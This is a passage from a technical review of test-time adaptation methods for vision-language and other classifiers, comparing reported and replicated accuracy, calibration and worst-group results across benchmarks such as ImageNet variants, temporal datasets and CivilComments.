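Karmanov et al. and Zhang et al. both tested on ImageNet and four variants. ImageNet-V2 contains newly collected photographs, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that standard models misclassify. The other two, ImageNet-R (renditions) and ImageNet-S (sketches), appeared in the previous section. The table gives both papers' results with the ViT-B/16 image encoder, a vision transformer.

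| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | V2 | A | R | S | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, one prompt per class | 66.7 | 60.9 | 47.9 | 74.0 | 46.1 | 59.1 |
| CLIP, averaged prompts | 68.3 | 61.9 | 49.9 | 77.7 | 48.2 | 61.2 |
| TDA | 69.5 | 64.7 | 60.1 | 80.2 | 50.5 | 65.0 |
| DPE | 71.9 | 65.4 | 59.6 | 80.4 | 52.3 | 65.9 |

DPE's average is 6.8 points higher than that of CLIP with one prompt per class, but 2.1 of those points come from averaging several prompts for each class, which requires no test images. On renditions, averaging prompts accounts for 3.7 of the 6.4 points gained, perhaps because varied wording suits images that aren't photographs. An operator should therefore try better prompts before adapting anything.

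Han and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues also report that their methods outperform earlier ones.

### Which gains survive a common test?

In *The Illusion of Progress?*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) reran about 15 adaptation methods with the same CLIP models and a single prompt, "a photo of a [CLASS]". Their benchmark includes TDA on all 15 datasets and DPE on ten fine-grained ones, such as aircraft models and pet breeds. It doesn't include DOTA or BCA, so their reported advantages haven't had the same check.

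| TDA's gain over CLIP (points) | Karmanov and colleagues | Sheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 10.2 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet-S | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Average | 3.8 | 1.5 |

The full gain on sketches remained, but the gain on renditions fell by almost half, and most of the large gain on ImageNet-A disappeared. TDA's gains on the two stylised datasets were consistent across the three image encoders Sheng and colleagues tried, at 2.2 to 2.8 points for sketches and 1.2 to 1.4 for renditions.

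The lost gain on ImageNet-A probably came from using many altered copies, or views, of each image. Sheng and colleagues gave TDA one lightly altered view per image. They also tested DMN, another method that stores information from past images, and its accuracy on ImageNet-A was 48.1% with one view and 59.5% with many. That 11-point difference is about the size of TDA's original gain there. A comparison between methods can therefore reflect the number of views per image more than how each method updates its prototypes.

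Zhang and colleagues reported that DPE beat TDA by 1.9 points on the fine-grained datasets with ViT-B/16, but in the retest the lead was 0.1 points. DPE scored 66.4%, TDA 66.3% and unadapted CLIP 63.7%. With the other two encoders, DPE did slightly worse than TDA. TDA's 2.6-point gain over CLIP depends heavily on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images where its accuracy rose by 11 points. Its average gain on the other nine datasets was 1.6 points.

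DPE was also much less stable than TDA when the starting model changed. Sheng and colleagues applied both methods to TeCoA, a version of CLIP trained to resist deliberately altered images. TDA raised average accuracy from 36.2% to 40.0%, while DPE cut it to 18.2%. On pet breeds, DPE cut accuracy from 76.0% to 2.8%, about the same as random guessing among the 37 breeds. An operator who replaces CLIP with a fine-tuned version can't assume DPE's published settings will still work.

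### More accurate but overconfident

Sheng and colleagues also measured calibration error. The table gives averages over the ten fine-grained datasets with a ResNet-50, for methods that learn from a stream.

| Method | What it does | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | nothing | 55.8 | 5.7 |
| DynaPrompt | trains several prompts | 56.7 | 7.4 |
| TDA | adds votes from cached images | 58.1 | 9.2 |
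| DMN | retrieves stored image features | 58.1 | 12.9 |
| BoostAdapter | adds altered views of the current image to a cache | 58.6 | 17.3 |
| ECALP | spreads labels through a graph | 59.4 | 32.2 |

The most accurate method had by far the worst calibration. Sheng and colleagues attribute the miscalibration to overconfidence. In TDA, the cached votes can widen the top class's lead while the softmax temperature stays the same.

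TDA's calibration got worse on only one of the two stylised datasets. On renditions, its calibration error was 0.9%, about the same as CLIP's 1.0%. On sketches, the error was 10.7%, compared with 3.1% for CLIP, so TDA's probabilities were much less reliable on the dataset where its gain best survived the retest. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) cites the benchmark's calibration results and notes that researchers designing these methods have focused on accuracy.

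### When most of the named classes never appear

An operator can add a class just by naming it, so they may list 1,000 species for a camera that will see only 20. Sheng and colleagues' benchmark doesn't test this case, but we can infer from the update rules what could go wrong.

In TDA and DPE, any images in the cache of an absent class are mislabelled. When a class is present, its real members usually arrive with lower entropy and replace the mistakes. When it is absent, only a more confident mistake can replace an earlier one, and the cache keeps adding to the score of a class that isn't there. *Multi-Cache Enhanced Prototype Learning for Test-Time Generalization of Vision-Language Models* warns that low-entropy images may be unreliable after a shift, which makes confident mistakes more likely. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also treats dependence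 on cached samples as a weakness and stores accumulated prototypes instead.

DOTA and BCA may have the opposite bias. They move the prototypes of classes that appear towards the images and leave those of absent classes at their text embeddings. This should favour the 20 species present, but it would also make the classifier slow to recognise any other species that appeared later.

### What is fair about Fair Context Learning?

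In *Fair Context Learning for Evidence-Balanced Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2026) call the treatment of two candidate classes fair if their text embeddings respond equally to visual features that the classes share. This definition doesn't involve demographic groups, and the experiments don't measure accuracy by group.

Their example is a green sleeping bag on grass. Its colour, long shape and outdoor setting also fit "tank", so many crops of the picture lead CLIP to that answer. Lowering entropy would then make CLIP more confident in the mistake, and a majority vote over the crops would repeat it. Fair Context Learning (FCL) instead tries to cancel the advantage that "tank" gets from the shared features:

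1. It makes 64 views of the image, keeps the 30% with the lowest entropy and lets them vote for up to ten candidate classes.
2. It blacks out parts of the image with 400 random masks and records how much each mask lowers each candidate's probability. Areas that matter to both classes in a pair count as shared evidence.
3. It takes two gradient steps on the prompt's learnable context so that, for each pair, the shared areas alone give a prediction close to 50–50. A second term in the training objective keeps the text embeddings near their original positions.
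4. It repeats the vote among the candidates with the new text embeddings.

FCL processes each image separately and carries nothing over to the next, so it can't learn about a changing population over time. It also assumes that shared features shouldn't favour either class, which isn't always right. If long green objects on grass are more often tanks than sleeping bags, FCL discards useful evidence. Yun and colleagues also say that the training objective gives less weight to pairs that are already balanced, but the printed weight, one minus the difference between the two classes' probabilities, is highest for those pairs.

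With ViT-B/16, FCL raised average accuracy on ImageNet and its four variants from 59.1% to 64.2%. The best of the eight competing methods reached 63.8%. FCL raised accuracy from 74.0% to 77.8% on renditions and from 46.2% to 48.3% on sketches, but three competitors did better on sketches.

On the ten fine-grained datasets, FCL averaged 65.8%, ahead of 64.9% for the best competitor. All of that lead came from the dataset of aircraft models, where FCL raised accuracy from 23.9% to 34.2%. Over the other nine, it was slightly behind TPT, an early method that tunes the prompt to lower entropy. The fairness step doesn't explain most of the aircraft gain, because adding it to the voting steps raised accuracy by at most 3.1 points on any fine-grained dataset, and by 1.2 on average. Accuracy fell by about two points on pets and on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, where CLIP was already accurate.

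Yun and colleagues compared FCL only with other methods that adapt to one image at a time. Their CLIP figures match those of Sheng and colleagues, so FCL can be roughly compared with TDA. FCL scored higher on the ImageNet datasets (64.2% against 60.6%) but slightly lower on the fine-grained ones (65.8% against 66.3%). With ten candidates, FCL also needs about 500 passes through the image encoder per image, while TDA can work with one.

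## Does it help when people, products and styles change?

Much of the evidence so far comes from images that were artificially corrupted or grouped by artistic style. Schirmer and colleagues compared STAD and seven other methods on three collections of real images that span many years. They tested each method with the classes shuffled and with the classes sorted, which separates the effect of changing appearance from the effect of the order in which classes arrive. Last-layer methods helped little when only the appearance of the classes changed, but sometimes helped a lot when examples of one class arrived together.

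### Three collections that span years

| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Training years | Test years | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | student's gender, 2 classes | 1930–1969 | 1970–2013 | small convolutional network |
| EVIS | type of electronic product or vehicle, 10 classes | 2009–2011 | 2012–2020 | ResNet-18 |
| FMoW-Time | land use in satellite images, 62 classes | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | DenseNet-121 |

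EVIS (evolving image search) contains 57,600 pictures from Google's image search, dated by upload time. Its classes change because manufacturers redesign their products. FMoW-Time has 141,696 satellite images, which change as technology and economic growth alter how people use land.

Schirmer and colleagues used three source models for each dataset, trained from different random seeds. Besides STAD, they tested T3A, LAME and five methods that adapt the feature extractor: recomputing batch statistics, Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT. SAR is a more cautious version of Tent, and SHOT trains the feature extractor so that its representations fit the original last layer.

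### When only the appearance changes

When the classes are shuffled, each batch is nearly balanced, so a method can improve only by adapting to how the classes look. The figures after ± are the spread across the three source models.

| Accuracy (%), shuffled classes | Yearbook | EVIS | FMoW-Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 81.30 ± 4.18 | 56.59 ± 0.92 | 68.94 ± 0.20 |
| Recomputed batch statistics | 84.54 ± 2.10 | 45.72 ± 2.79 | 67.60 ± 0.44 |
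| CoTTA | 84.35 ± 2.13 | 46.13 ± 2.86 | 68.50 ± 0.25 |
| SHOT | 85.17 ± 1.89 | 45.93 ± 2.75 | 68.02 ± 0.51 |
| LAME | 81.60 ± 3.99 | 56.67 ± 0.99 | 68.32 ± 0.32 |
| T3A | 83.49 ± 2.55 | 57.63 ± 0.77 | 66.77 ± 0.26 |
| STAD-vMF | 85.50 ± 1.34 | 56.67 ± 0.82 | 68.87 ± 0.06 |
| STAD, Gaussian | 86.22 ± 0.84 | – | – |

Tent and SAR scored within 0.3 points of recomputed batch statistics on all three datasets.

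On the portraits, every method helped at least slightly. STAD-vMF gained 4.2 points on average and about 10 in some years of the 1980s. SHOT came within 0.4 points of it, so there is little reason here to prefer adapting the last layer. STAD-vMF also recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost to the shift, measured against the source model's 98.0% on portraits from the training period.

The spread of 4.18 points, almost as large as the 4.2-point gain, measures how much the source models differ from one another, not how uncertain the gain is. After adaptation with STAD-vMF, the spread was only 1.34 points. If the same three models went through both tests, the weaker ones must have tended to gain more. But three seeds are too few to predict how large the gain would be for a fourth.

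On EVIS, T3A raised accuracy by one point, while STAD-vMF and LAME left it almost unchanged. The methods that adapt the feature extractor lost between 10 and 11 points, even though the batches were nearly balanced. On the satellite images, no method beat the source model. STAD-vMF came closest, and T3A lost 2.2 points.

Schirmer and colleagues describe the shift as recurring on the portraits, progressive on EVIS and rapid on the satellite images. STAD assumes gradual change, which may explain why it failed to help on the satellite images, but not why it gained so little on EVIS. Another possible reason is the number of examples per class in each batch. Each batch of the shuffled yearbook stream held a whole year of portraits, so there were plenty of examples per class, compared with about ten on EVIS and about one on the satellite images. This can't be the whole explanation either, because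 STAD-vMF still scored 84.3% on the portraits when they arrived one at a time.

### When each class arrives together

Schirmer and colleagues then sorted the streams by class, with the classes in random order.

| Accuracy (%), class-sorted | Yearbook | EVIS | FMoW-Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 81.30 | 56.59 | 68.94 |
| Recomputed batch statistics | 70.47 | 14.48 | 10.14 |
| CoTTA | 66.12 | 14.71 | 10.19 |
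| LAME | 82.70 | 69.37 | 83.05 |
| T3A | 83.46 | 57.32 | 66.83 |
| STAD-vMF | 84.46 | 62.08 | 86.25 |

All five feature-extractor methods, which depend on the statistics of the current batch, fell to about 10% on the satellite images. T3A does not depend on the order in which data arrive, and its results hardly changed. LAME and STAD-vMF improved sharply on EVIS and the satellite images. LAME was the best method on EVIS, although its spread there was 5.4 points.

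### Why a batch of one class is easier to cluster

Suppose a classifier has 62 classes, none of which has changed since training. A picture of a hospital has a cosine of 0.30 with the hospital weight vector and 0.32 with the school one, so the source model labels it a school. Any two hospital pictures have a cosine of 0.50 with each other. To keep the arithmetic simple, each picture counts fully towards its predicted class, and each old weight counts as much as ten pictures. This is the ratio Schirmer and colleagues used for class-sorted streams, ignoring the shrinkage described earlier.

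In a shuffled batch of 64, this may well be the only picture of a hospital. The update moves the school weight towards it, raising their cosine from 0.32 to 0.41 if no other picture affects that weight. The hospital weight doesn't move, so the update makes the mistake worse.

In a class-sorted batch, all 64 pictures show hospitals. Suppose the source model labels 44 of them correctly and puts the other 20 in ten wrong classes, two in each. The school weight moves a little towards its two pictures, and the misclassified picture's cosine with it rises to 0.44. The hospital weight moves much further, towards the average of its 44 pictures. If those pictures had a cosine of 0.35 with the old hospital weight, the misclassified picture's cosine with the new weight is 0.67, so the classifier now labels it a hospital.

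The classifier has corrected the error without any change in how hospitals look. The correct label prevailed because the wrong predictions were spread over many classes, while the correct ones were all in one. A shuffled batch has too few examples of each class for this to happen.

STAD's 17-point gain on the class-sorted satellite images is therefore no evidence that it tracks changes in land use. If tracking explained the gain, STAD should also have improved on the shuffled stream, but it scored slightly below the source model there. LAME's result supports the same conclusion, because LAME carries nothing over between batches and still gained 14 points.

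### The same gain without any passage of time

CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 are new test sets that researchers built by repeating the procedures behind CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their photographs differ somewhat from the originals, but the streams contain no year-by-year change for a method to track.

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10.1, shuffled | CIFAR-10.1, class-sorted | ImageNetV2, shuffled | ImageNetV2, class-sorted |
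|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 88.25 | 88.25 | 63.18 | 63.18 |
| Recomputed batch statistics | 86.45 | 23.83 | 62.69 | 43.20 |
| T3A | 88.28 | 89.00 | 62.86 | 63.47 |
| LAME | 88.20 | 92.42 | 63.15 | 80.47 |
| STAD-vMF | 88.42 | 92.23 | 62.39 | 81.46 |

STAD gained 18.3 points on class-sorted ImageNetV2, slightly more than on the class-sorted satellite images. With shuffled classes, STAD lost 0.8 points and no method improved on the source model. The largest gain on shuffled CIFAR-10.1 was 0.2 points.

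Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming*, found much the same on ImageNetV2 with a vision transformer. The source model scored 62.97%, T3A 62.93% and LAME 63.00%. The best of the twelve methods they tried reached 63.44%. An operator whose inputs are newer photographs of the same kinds of object can expect almost no improvement from any of these methods.

### One image at a time

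Small batches remove most of the benefit that STAD-vMF gets from class-sorted data. With batches of one, it scored 71.22% on the class-sorted satellite images, a gain of 2.3 points, compared with 17.3 points with batches of 64. A window of four single-image batches holds four images instead of 256, so it provides much less evidence about which class is currently common.

| Accuracy (%), batches of one | Yearbook, shuffled | Yearbook, class-sorted | EVIS, shuffled | EVIS, class-sorted | FMoW-Time, shuffled | FMoW-Time, class-sorted |
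|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 81.30 | 81.30 | 56.59 | 56.59 | 68.94 | 68.94 |
| Recomputed batch statistics | 73.32 | 73.32 | 11.12 | 11.12 | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| LAME | 81.29 | 81.30 | 56.59 | 56.59 | 68.94 | 68.94 |
| T3A | 83.51 | 83.44 | 57.63 | 57.40 | 66.78 | 66.87 |
| STAD-vMF | 84.32 | 81.49 | 56.15 | 58.02 | 68.88 | 71.22 |

With one image per batch, LAME necessarily matches the source model because the image has no neighbours. T3A keeps almost exactly the accuracy it had with larger batches, whether that was better or worse than the source model's. STAD-vMF loses nearly all of its advantage on the class-sorted portraits. Schirmer and colleagues found that STAD-vMF worked best with batches of about 16 on the class-sorted streams of EVIS and FMoW-Time, so an operator who can wait for a few more images may gain a good deal of accuracy.

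### How much can order contribute by itself?

Kim and colleagues varied the order more gently when they tested OATTA, their method for learning the order of the classes. They drew streams from the same small photographs in ten classes and changed only the probability that each image had the same class as the one before.

| Chance that the class repeats | Average run length | Unadapted model (%) | With OATTA (%) |
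|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 images | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| 50% | 2 images | 77.1 | 77.6 |
| 90% | 10 images | 76.9 | 80.6 |
| 98% | 50 images | 77.1 | 83.5 |

The photographs in each class did not change in appearance during the stream, so all of the improvement came from their order. These figures include OATTA's safeguard against uninformative order. Without it, the average gain over five starting methods rose from 6.4 to 12.2 points with runs of 50 images, but OATTA lowered performance by 3.9 points on a random stream, where the order carries no useful information.

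The classifier also has to be accurate enough for its predictions to reveal the pattern. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test on heavily corrupted photographs, OATTA helped more when the unadapted model was more accurate. A line fitted to the results showed zero gain when the unadapted model's accuracy was about 48%.

Gains were much smaller on natural streams than on artificial ones. On wildlife-camera images in their original order, OATTA raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.8 points, one of its larger gains on real data. *ADVMEM* (2025) introduces another test with natural runs, built from short video sequences that each follow one object, and reports that existing adaptation methods have significant weaknesses on this test. Results like these are a better guide for a camera operator than the 17-point gain on sorted satellite images.

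### Changes of artistic style

Liu and colleagues tested a vision transformer on the 30,000 artistic renditions of ImageNet-R, which cover 200 classes, in batches of 64.

| Method | What it changes | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | nothing | 41.83 |
| T3A | class weight vectors | 41.78 ± 0.12 |
| LAME | predictions | 41.77 ± 0.01 |
| TACT | representations and class weight vectors | 43.59 ± 0.02 |
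| Tent | feature extractor | 42.08 ± 0.05 |
| SHOT | feature extractor | 48.79 ± 0.08 |

T3A made no difference on ImageNet-R, although it gained about 2.5 points on the sketches and cartoons of PACS in Iwasawa and Matsuo's tests. One likely reason is that the pseudo-labels were less accurate on ImageNet-R. The source model was right about three-quarters of the time on the PACS sketches, which have only seven classes, but less than half of the time on ImageNet-R. A shortage of examples is a less convincing explanation, since ImageNet-R averages 150 images per class.

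SHOT gained 7 points without using labels for training, but it did so by changing the feature extractor. Liu and colleagues' own method, TACT, sits between the two approaches. It makes altered copies of each image and finds the directions in which their representations vary most. It then removes those directions from the image's representation and from the class weight vectors, on the assumption that they carry irrelevant features such as background or texture.

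TACT gained 1.8 points on the renditions with the feature extractor frozen. It depends on choosing alterations that preserve the useful features, which general-purpose ones don't always do. Changing the colours in a picture of a strawberry, for example, removes a good clue to what it shows. TACT also usually needs at least 128 copies of each image, so it loses much of the speed that makes last-layer methods attractive.

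### Corrupted images give the opposite ranking

The CIFAR-10-C streams, in which each corruption grew more severe in five stages, favoured the feature-extractor methods.

| Accuracy (%) | Mildest corruption | Heaviest corruption | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 86.90 | 56.48 | 73.46 |
| LAME | 86.94 | 56.47 | 73.48 |
| T3A | 87.83 | 57.90 | 74.94 |
| STAD-vMF | 88.21 | 62.44 | 76.99 |
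| Recomputed batch statistics | 90.18 | 79.27 | 85.41 |
| CoTTA | 90.62 | 85.27 | 88.23 |

CoTTA gained almost 15 points on average, while STAD-vMF gained 3.5. Under the heaviest corruption, CoTTA was nearly 23 points ahead. STAD followed this gradual drift, but it couldn't repair representations that noise and blur had damaged.

On EVIS, CoTTA lost more than 10 points and STAD-vMF lost none. A ranking of methods on corrupted images is therefore a poor guide to how they will perform on products that change over the years. Results on EVIS are also a poor basis for choosing a last-layer method for cameras that are getting dirty or noisy.

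### Settings chosen with the test labels

These scores are optimistic, because Schirmer and colleagues chose most of the settings by comparing accuracy on the test data, which requires labels. On every dataset except CIFAR-10-C, they tried all combinations of a list of values for each method and reported the best result. T3A had six candidate settings, LAME three, STAD-vMF four and CoTTA sixty. On CIFAR-10-C, they reused published settings where earlier work had tested a method on the same kind of stream.

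They also searched for the best settings separately for shuffled and class-sorted streams. On ImageNetV2, the best settings for STAD-vMF were κ_trans = 100 and κ_ems = 1,000 with shuffled classes, and κ_trans = 1,000 and κ_ems = 100 with sorted classes. A wildlife camera could record mixed species in the morning and a single herd in the afternoon, and its operator would have to use the same settings for both. The published scores don't show how much the wrong settings would reduce accuracy.

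Choosing settings with test labels makes the positive results less convincing and the negative ones more so. The five feature-extractor methods lost at least 10 points on EVIS even though their settings were chosen using labels, and choosing without labels would be unlikely to do better. The same applies to T3A on the satellite images. Liu and colleagues also used test labels to choose settings, so T3A's failure on the renditions is convincing, but SHOT's 7-point gain may be hard to reproduce in deployment.

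### Newer comparisons over time

In *BayesTTA*, Cui, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on yearbook portraits from 1930–2013 and satellite images from 2002–2017. Their comparison includes TDA and DPE but not STAD, T3A or LAME, so it doesn't replicate the earlier one. Their method, BayesTTA, estimates a Gaussian distribution for each class, as DOTA does. It also uses the resulting predictions to train the image encoder's normalisation layers.

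| Accuracy (%) | Yearbook, ResNet-50 | Yearbook, ViT-B/16 | Satellite, ResNet-50 | Satellite, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, averaged prompts | 90.6 | 95.7 | 12.6 | 20.7 |
| TDA | 90.4 | 95.7 | 13.6 | 20.5 |
| DPE | 81.6 | 90.1 | 12.5 | 18.9 |
| BayesTTA | 91.7 | 96.3 | 15.4 | 23.6 |

TDA helped in only one of the four cases, and DPE did worse than unadapted CLIP in all of them. BayesTTA gained between 0.6 and 3.0 points. The table doesn't report the spread of the results, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

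Unadapted CLIP was also more accurate on the portraits than the best adapted small network that Schirmer and colleagues tested, which reached 86.2%. The two tests cover different years, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but replacing an old source model may help more than adapting it.

Most of BayesTTA's gain probably comes from fitting CLIP to satellite images in general, rather than from following change over the years. With ViT-B/16, it was already 3.5 points ahead of CLIP with averaged prompts on images from 2002, the first year of the stream. Its average lead over all the years was 3.0 points, and in 2017 it was 0.2 points behind. BayesTTA's averages also give early and late images equal weight, so they respond more slowly to change as the stream goes on.

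The same results show why a rising accuracy curve can mislead. Unadapted CLIP scored 13.4% on images from 2002 and 22.7% on images from 2017 because some years' images are easier to classify than others. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) proposes metrics for temporal shift that aim to separate adaptation from the difficulty of each year's data.

Cui and colleagues also ran BayesTTA with the image encoder frozen, using a ResNet-50. On satellite images, it kept 2.7 points of its 2.8-point gain over CLIP with averaged prompts. It kept 1.3 of 17.4 points on photographs with artificial changes in lighting, and 3.9 of 40.3 on handwritten digits rotated by up to 80°. As in the comparison between EVIS and CIFAR-10-C, changing the earlier layers mattered most when the shift was a simple transformation of the whole image.

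Training a more robust model in advance doesn't remove the need for these methods. Yao and colleagues compared 13 training approaches on data that drift over time, and none was consistently more robust than ordinary training. Adaptation may not be enough either. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, tracked the running error of Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT on two of the same datasets. They set an error limit five points above a cautious estimate of the error in the training period. The error rose steadily on the satellite images but stayed below the limit, while all four methods exceeded it on the yearbook portraits.

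## Does it help the groups the model serves worst?

Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups of people. Most last-layer methods don't take groups into account. On a test where the training data contain a misleading link between group and label, T3A and LAME raised accuracy for the worst-served group by only about one point. TACT, which is meant to remove the link, raised it by 16 points, but its designers had to know the link in advance.

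### Three changes called demographic shift

People use "demographic shift" for three different changes, and a method that handles one of them may do nothing for the others.

**The mix of groups changes.** An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of a rise in the proportion of female candidates. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate for one group and 75% for another. If the second group grows from 10% to 50% of the stream, average accuracy falls from 93% to 85%, although accuracy within each group stays the same. An operator with a labelled test set can predict this fall by giving more weight to examples from the growing group. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) uses this method to simulate a new population.

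The images in a group can change in appearance while the group and the label stay the same. In the yearbook portraits, for example, women's hairstyles change.

**The link between group and label can change.** A disease might become more common in one ethnic group but not in others. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) study this case in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, assuming that the sick and healthy members of each group look the same as before.

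A method that doesn't know who belongs to which group can easily confuse a change in the mix of groups with a change in how those groups look. If a hospital starts to see more elderly patients, the average X-ray in each class will change, even if elderly patients' X-rays look the same as before. Xiao and Snoek therefore list subpopulation problems under conditional shift, in which the appearance of each class changes.

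### How the average can rise while one group loses

T3A and STAD give each class a single weight vector, so the largest group in the class has the most influence on how that vector changes. T3A's entropy filter can add to the imbalance. If the model is less confident about a minority's images, the filter discards them first, and the vector then represents only the majority.

In the earlier example in the plane, the boundary between classes A and B starts at 45°. Suppose the arrows of a majority group, which makes up 90% of the stream, turn by 30°, while the minority's arrows stay where they were. If both templates turn by 30° to follow the majority, the boundary moves to 75°, and the classifier mistakes a fifth of the minority's class B for class A.

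| Accuracy (%), classes equally common | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 90 | 100 |
| Minority | 100 | 90 |
| Average | 91 | 99 |
| Worst group | 90 | 90 |

Average accuracy rises by 8 points, while the minority group's accuracy falls by 10. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the model serves worst, doesn't change, because the minority is now the worst-served group and its accuracy is the same as the previous worst group's was before adaptation. An operator should therefore compare every group's accuracy before and after adaptation.

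The main yearbook results don't show whether STAD helps the groups the model serves worst, because Schirmer and colleagues report accuracy by year, not by demographic group. STAD raised average accuracy by about four points, but accuracy could have fallen for some students. This risk is real because the mix of students changed over the century.

### Toxic comments and the people they mention

CivilComments is a collection of online comments that a classifier must label as toxic or harmless. In the training data, comments that mention certain groups are more often toxic, so a model can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity and wrongly flag harmless comments about those groups. The benchmark computes accuracy separately for the toxic and harmless comments that mention each of eight categories: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. It therefore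 measures how the classifier treats comments about these people, regardless of who wrote them.

Liu and colleagues tested adaptation methods on the 133,782 test comments, using DistilBERT, a small language model.

| Method | What it changes | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | nothing | 55.38 |
| T3A | class weight vectors | 56.43 ± 0.00 |
| LAME | predictions | 56.24 ± 0.10 |
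| TAST | added modules | 56.56 ± 0.20 |
| Tent | feature extractor | 55.38 ± 0.00 |
| SHOT | feature extractor | 13.93 ± 0.97 |
| TACT | representations and class weight vectors | 71.80 ± 0.35 |

SHOT's result is far worse than guessing, even though Liu and colleagues used test labels to choose its settings. One likely cause is that SHOT's training objective rewards spreading predictions evenly over the classes, and toxic comments are much rarer than harmless ones. SHOT gained 7 points on the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R, so a good result on a change of style is weak evidence of how a method will affect different groups.

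### Why averaging keeps the misleading feature

Suppose each comment's representation has two entries. The first records how hostile the wording is, from −0.6 for harmless to 0.6 for toxic. The second is 1 if the comment mentions a certain group and −1 if it doesn't. Because hostile wording and mentions of the group were correlated in training, the class weight vector for "toxic" is (0.6, 1) and the one for "harmless" is (−0.6, −1).

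A harmless comment that mentions the group has the representation (−0.6, 1). It scores 0.64 for toxic and −0.64 for harmless, so the source model flags it, and T3A adds it to the support set for "toxic". If half the comments in that set are really harmless ones of this kind, their average is (0, 1). The evidence from the wording cancels out and only the mention remains, so the new prototype relies on the misleading feature even more than the old weight vector did.

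Averaging examples removes what varies among them but not what they all share. If every example in the set contains the mention, adding more examples makes the average more stable but doesn't remove the mention. An entropy filter doesn't help either, because the model is confident about comments that contain a mention. NEO, which subtracts the average of the whole stream, would remove the mention only if every comment in the stream had one.

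### TACT: find the direction and remove it

TACT (test-time adaptation by causal trimming), the method tried earlier on artistic renditions, takes these steps for each comment:

1. It makes altered copies that differ only in the suspected feature. Liu and colleagues added a harmless sentence before or after the comment, such as "This is a post about females and males." They had ChatGPT write 20 sentences for each of four topics: gender, sexuality, religion and race.
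2. It computes the representations of the original and all the copies, then uses principal component analysis to find the direction e_1 in which they vary most, and further directions if needed.
3. It removes the part of the representation that lies along the m strongest directions:

   ĥ = h − Σ_{i=1}^{m} (h · e_i) e_i.

4. It removes the same directions from every class weight vector.
5. It averages the trimmed weight vectors over the batch and over all earlier batches, and classifies the comment by the dot product of ĥ with these averages.

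In the example with two entries, the added sentences change only the second entry, so e_1 is (0, 1). Trimming turns the misclassified comment into (−0.6, 0) and the weight vectors for toxic and harmless into (0.6, 0) and (−0.6, 0). The comment now scores −0.36 for toxic and 0.36 for harmless, so it is correctly classified as harmless.

Trimming the weight vectors (step 4) makes no difference for a single comment, because ĥ's dot product with the removed directions is already zero. It matters only because TACT averages the weight vectors over many comments, each of which gives a slightly different estimate of the directions to remove. Liu and colleagues' ablation fits this explanation. Trimming only the representations raised worst-group accuracy from 55.38% to 67.84%, about three-quarters of the full gain. Using the averaged weight vectors with untrimmed representations raised it to 62.41%,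 and doing both raised it to 71.80%.

### What TACT costs

TACT depends on someone knowing what to vary in the text. The added sentences name the same categories that the benchmark uses to form its groups, so the result doesn't show that TACT would help a group its designers hadn't thought of, such as disabled people. If the wording that identifies a group is itself an insult, removing the direction could also remove useful evidence of toxicity. Liu and colleagues say the most effective way to choose the alterations is to try them on a small labelled sample of test data, which many operators won't have.

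TACT is also slow. On a set of 724 bird recordings, T3A took 8 seconds, TACT with 128 copies per recording took 112, and TACT with 512 copies took 324.

The 16-point gain depends heavily on the weak starting model. Before any adaptation, BERT, a larger language model, scored 67.62% on the worst group, 12 points more than the small model. TACT raised BERT's score to 69.76%, while T3A lowered it to 67.46%.

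An operator who can retrain the model can also use the altered copies as extra training data. Liu and colleagues tried this on CivilComments, Camelyon17 and Birdcalls. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue, which the classifier must label as tumour or normal. Birdcalls contains the bird recordings, which vary in habitat and microphone settings.

| | Ordinary training | Ordinary training + TACT | Trained on altered copies | Trained on altered copies + TACT |
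|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy (%) | 55.38 | 71.80 | 64.60 | 68.84 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy (%) | 62.31 | 70.17 | 74.09 | 77.27 |
| Birdcalls, macro F1 (%) | 22.74 | 31.14 | 29.86 | 30.57 |

Training on altered copies gave most of TACT's gain on Birdcalls. On Camelyon17, the gain from this training alone was larger than TACT's total gain. The training was less effective on CivilComments, where TACT worked best on the model with ordinary training.

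Neither Camelyon17 nor Birdcalls tests performance on separate demographic groups. Patient demographics contribute to the shift in Camelyon17, but the score is average accuracy. Birdcalls uses macro F1, which accounts for both missed birds and false alarms and gives rare species the same weight as common ones. T3A scored 69.96% on Camelyon17, almost as high as TACT, and 26.16% on Birdcalls.

Camelyon17 also shows that the right alteration is hard to guess. Varying the colour of the tissue stain, the obvious choice for microscope slides, gave TACT its 70.17%. RandomAugment, a general-purpose set of image changes, reached 79.71%, but only when Liu and colleagues kept the strongest direction and removed weaker ones. Removing the strongest direction lowered accuracy, perhaps because that direction contained features of the tumours.

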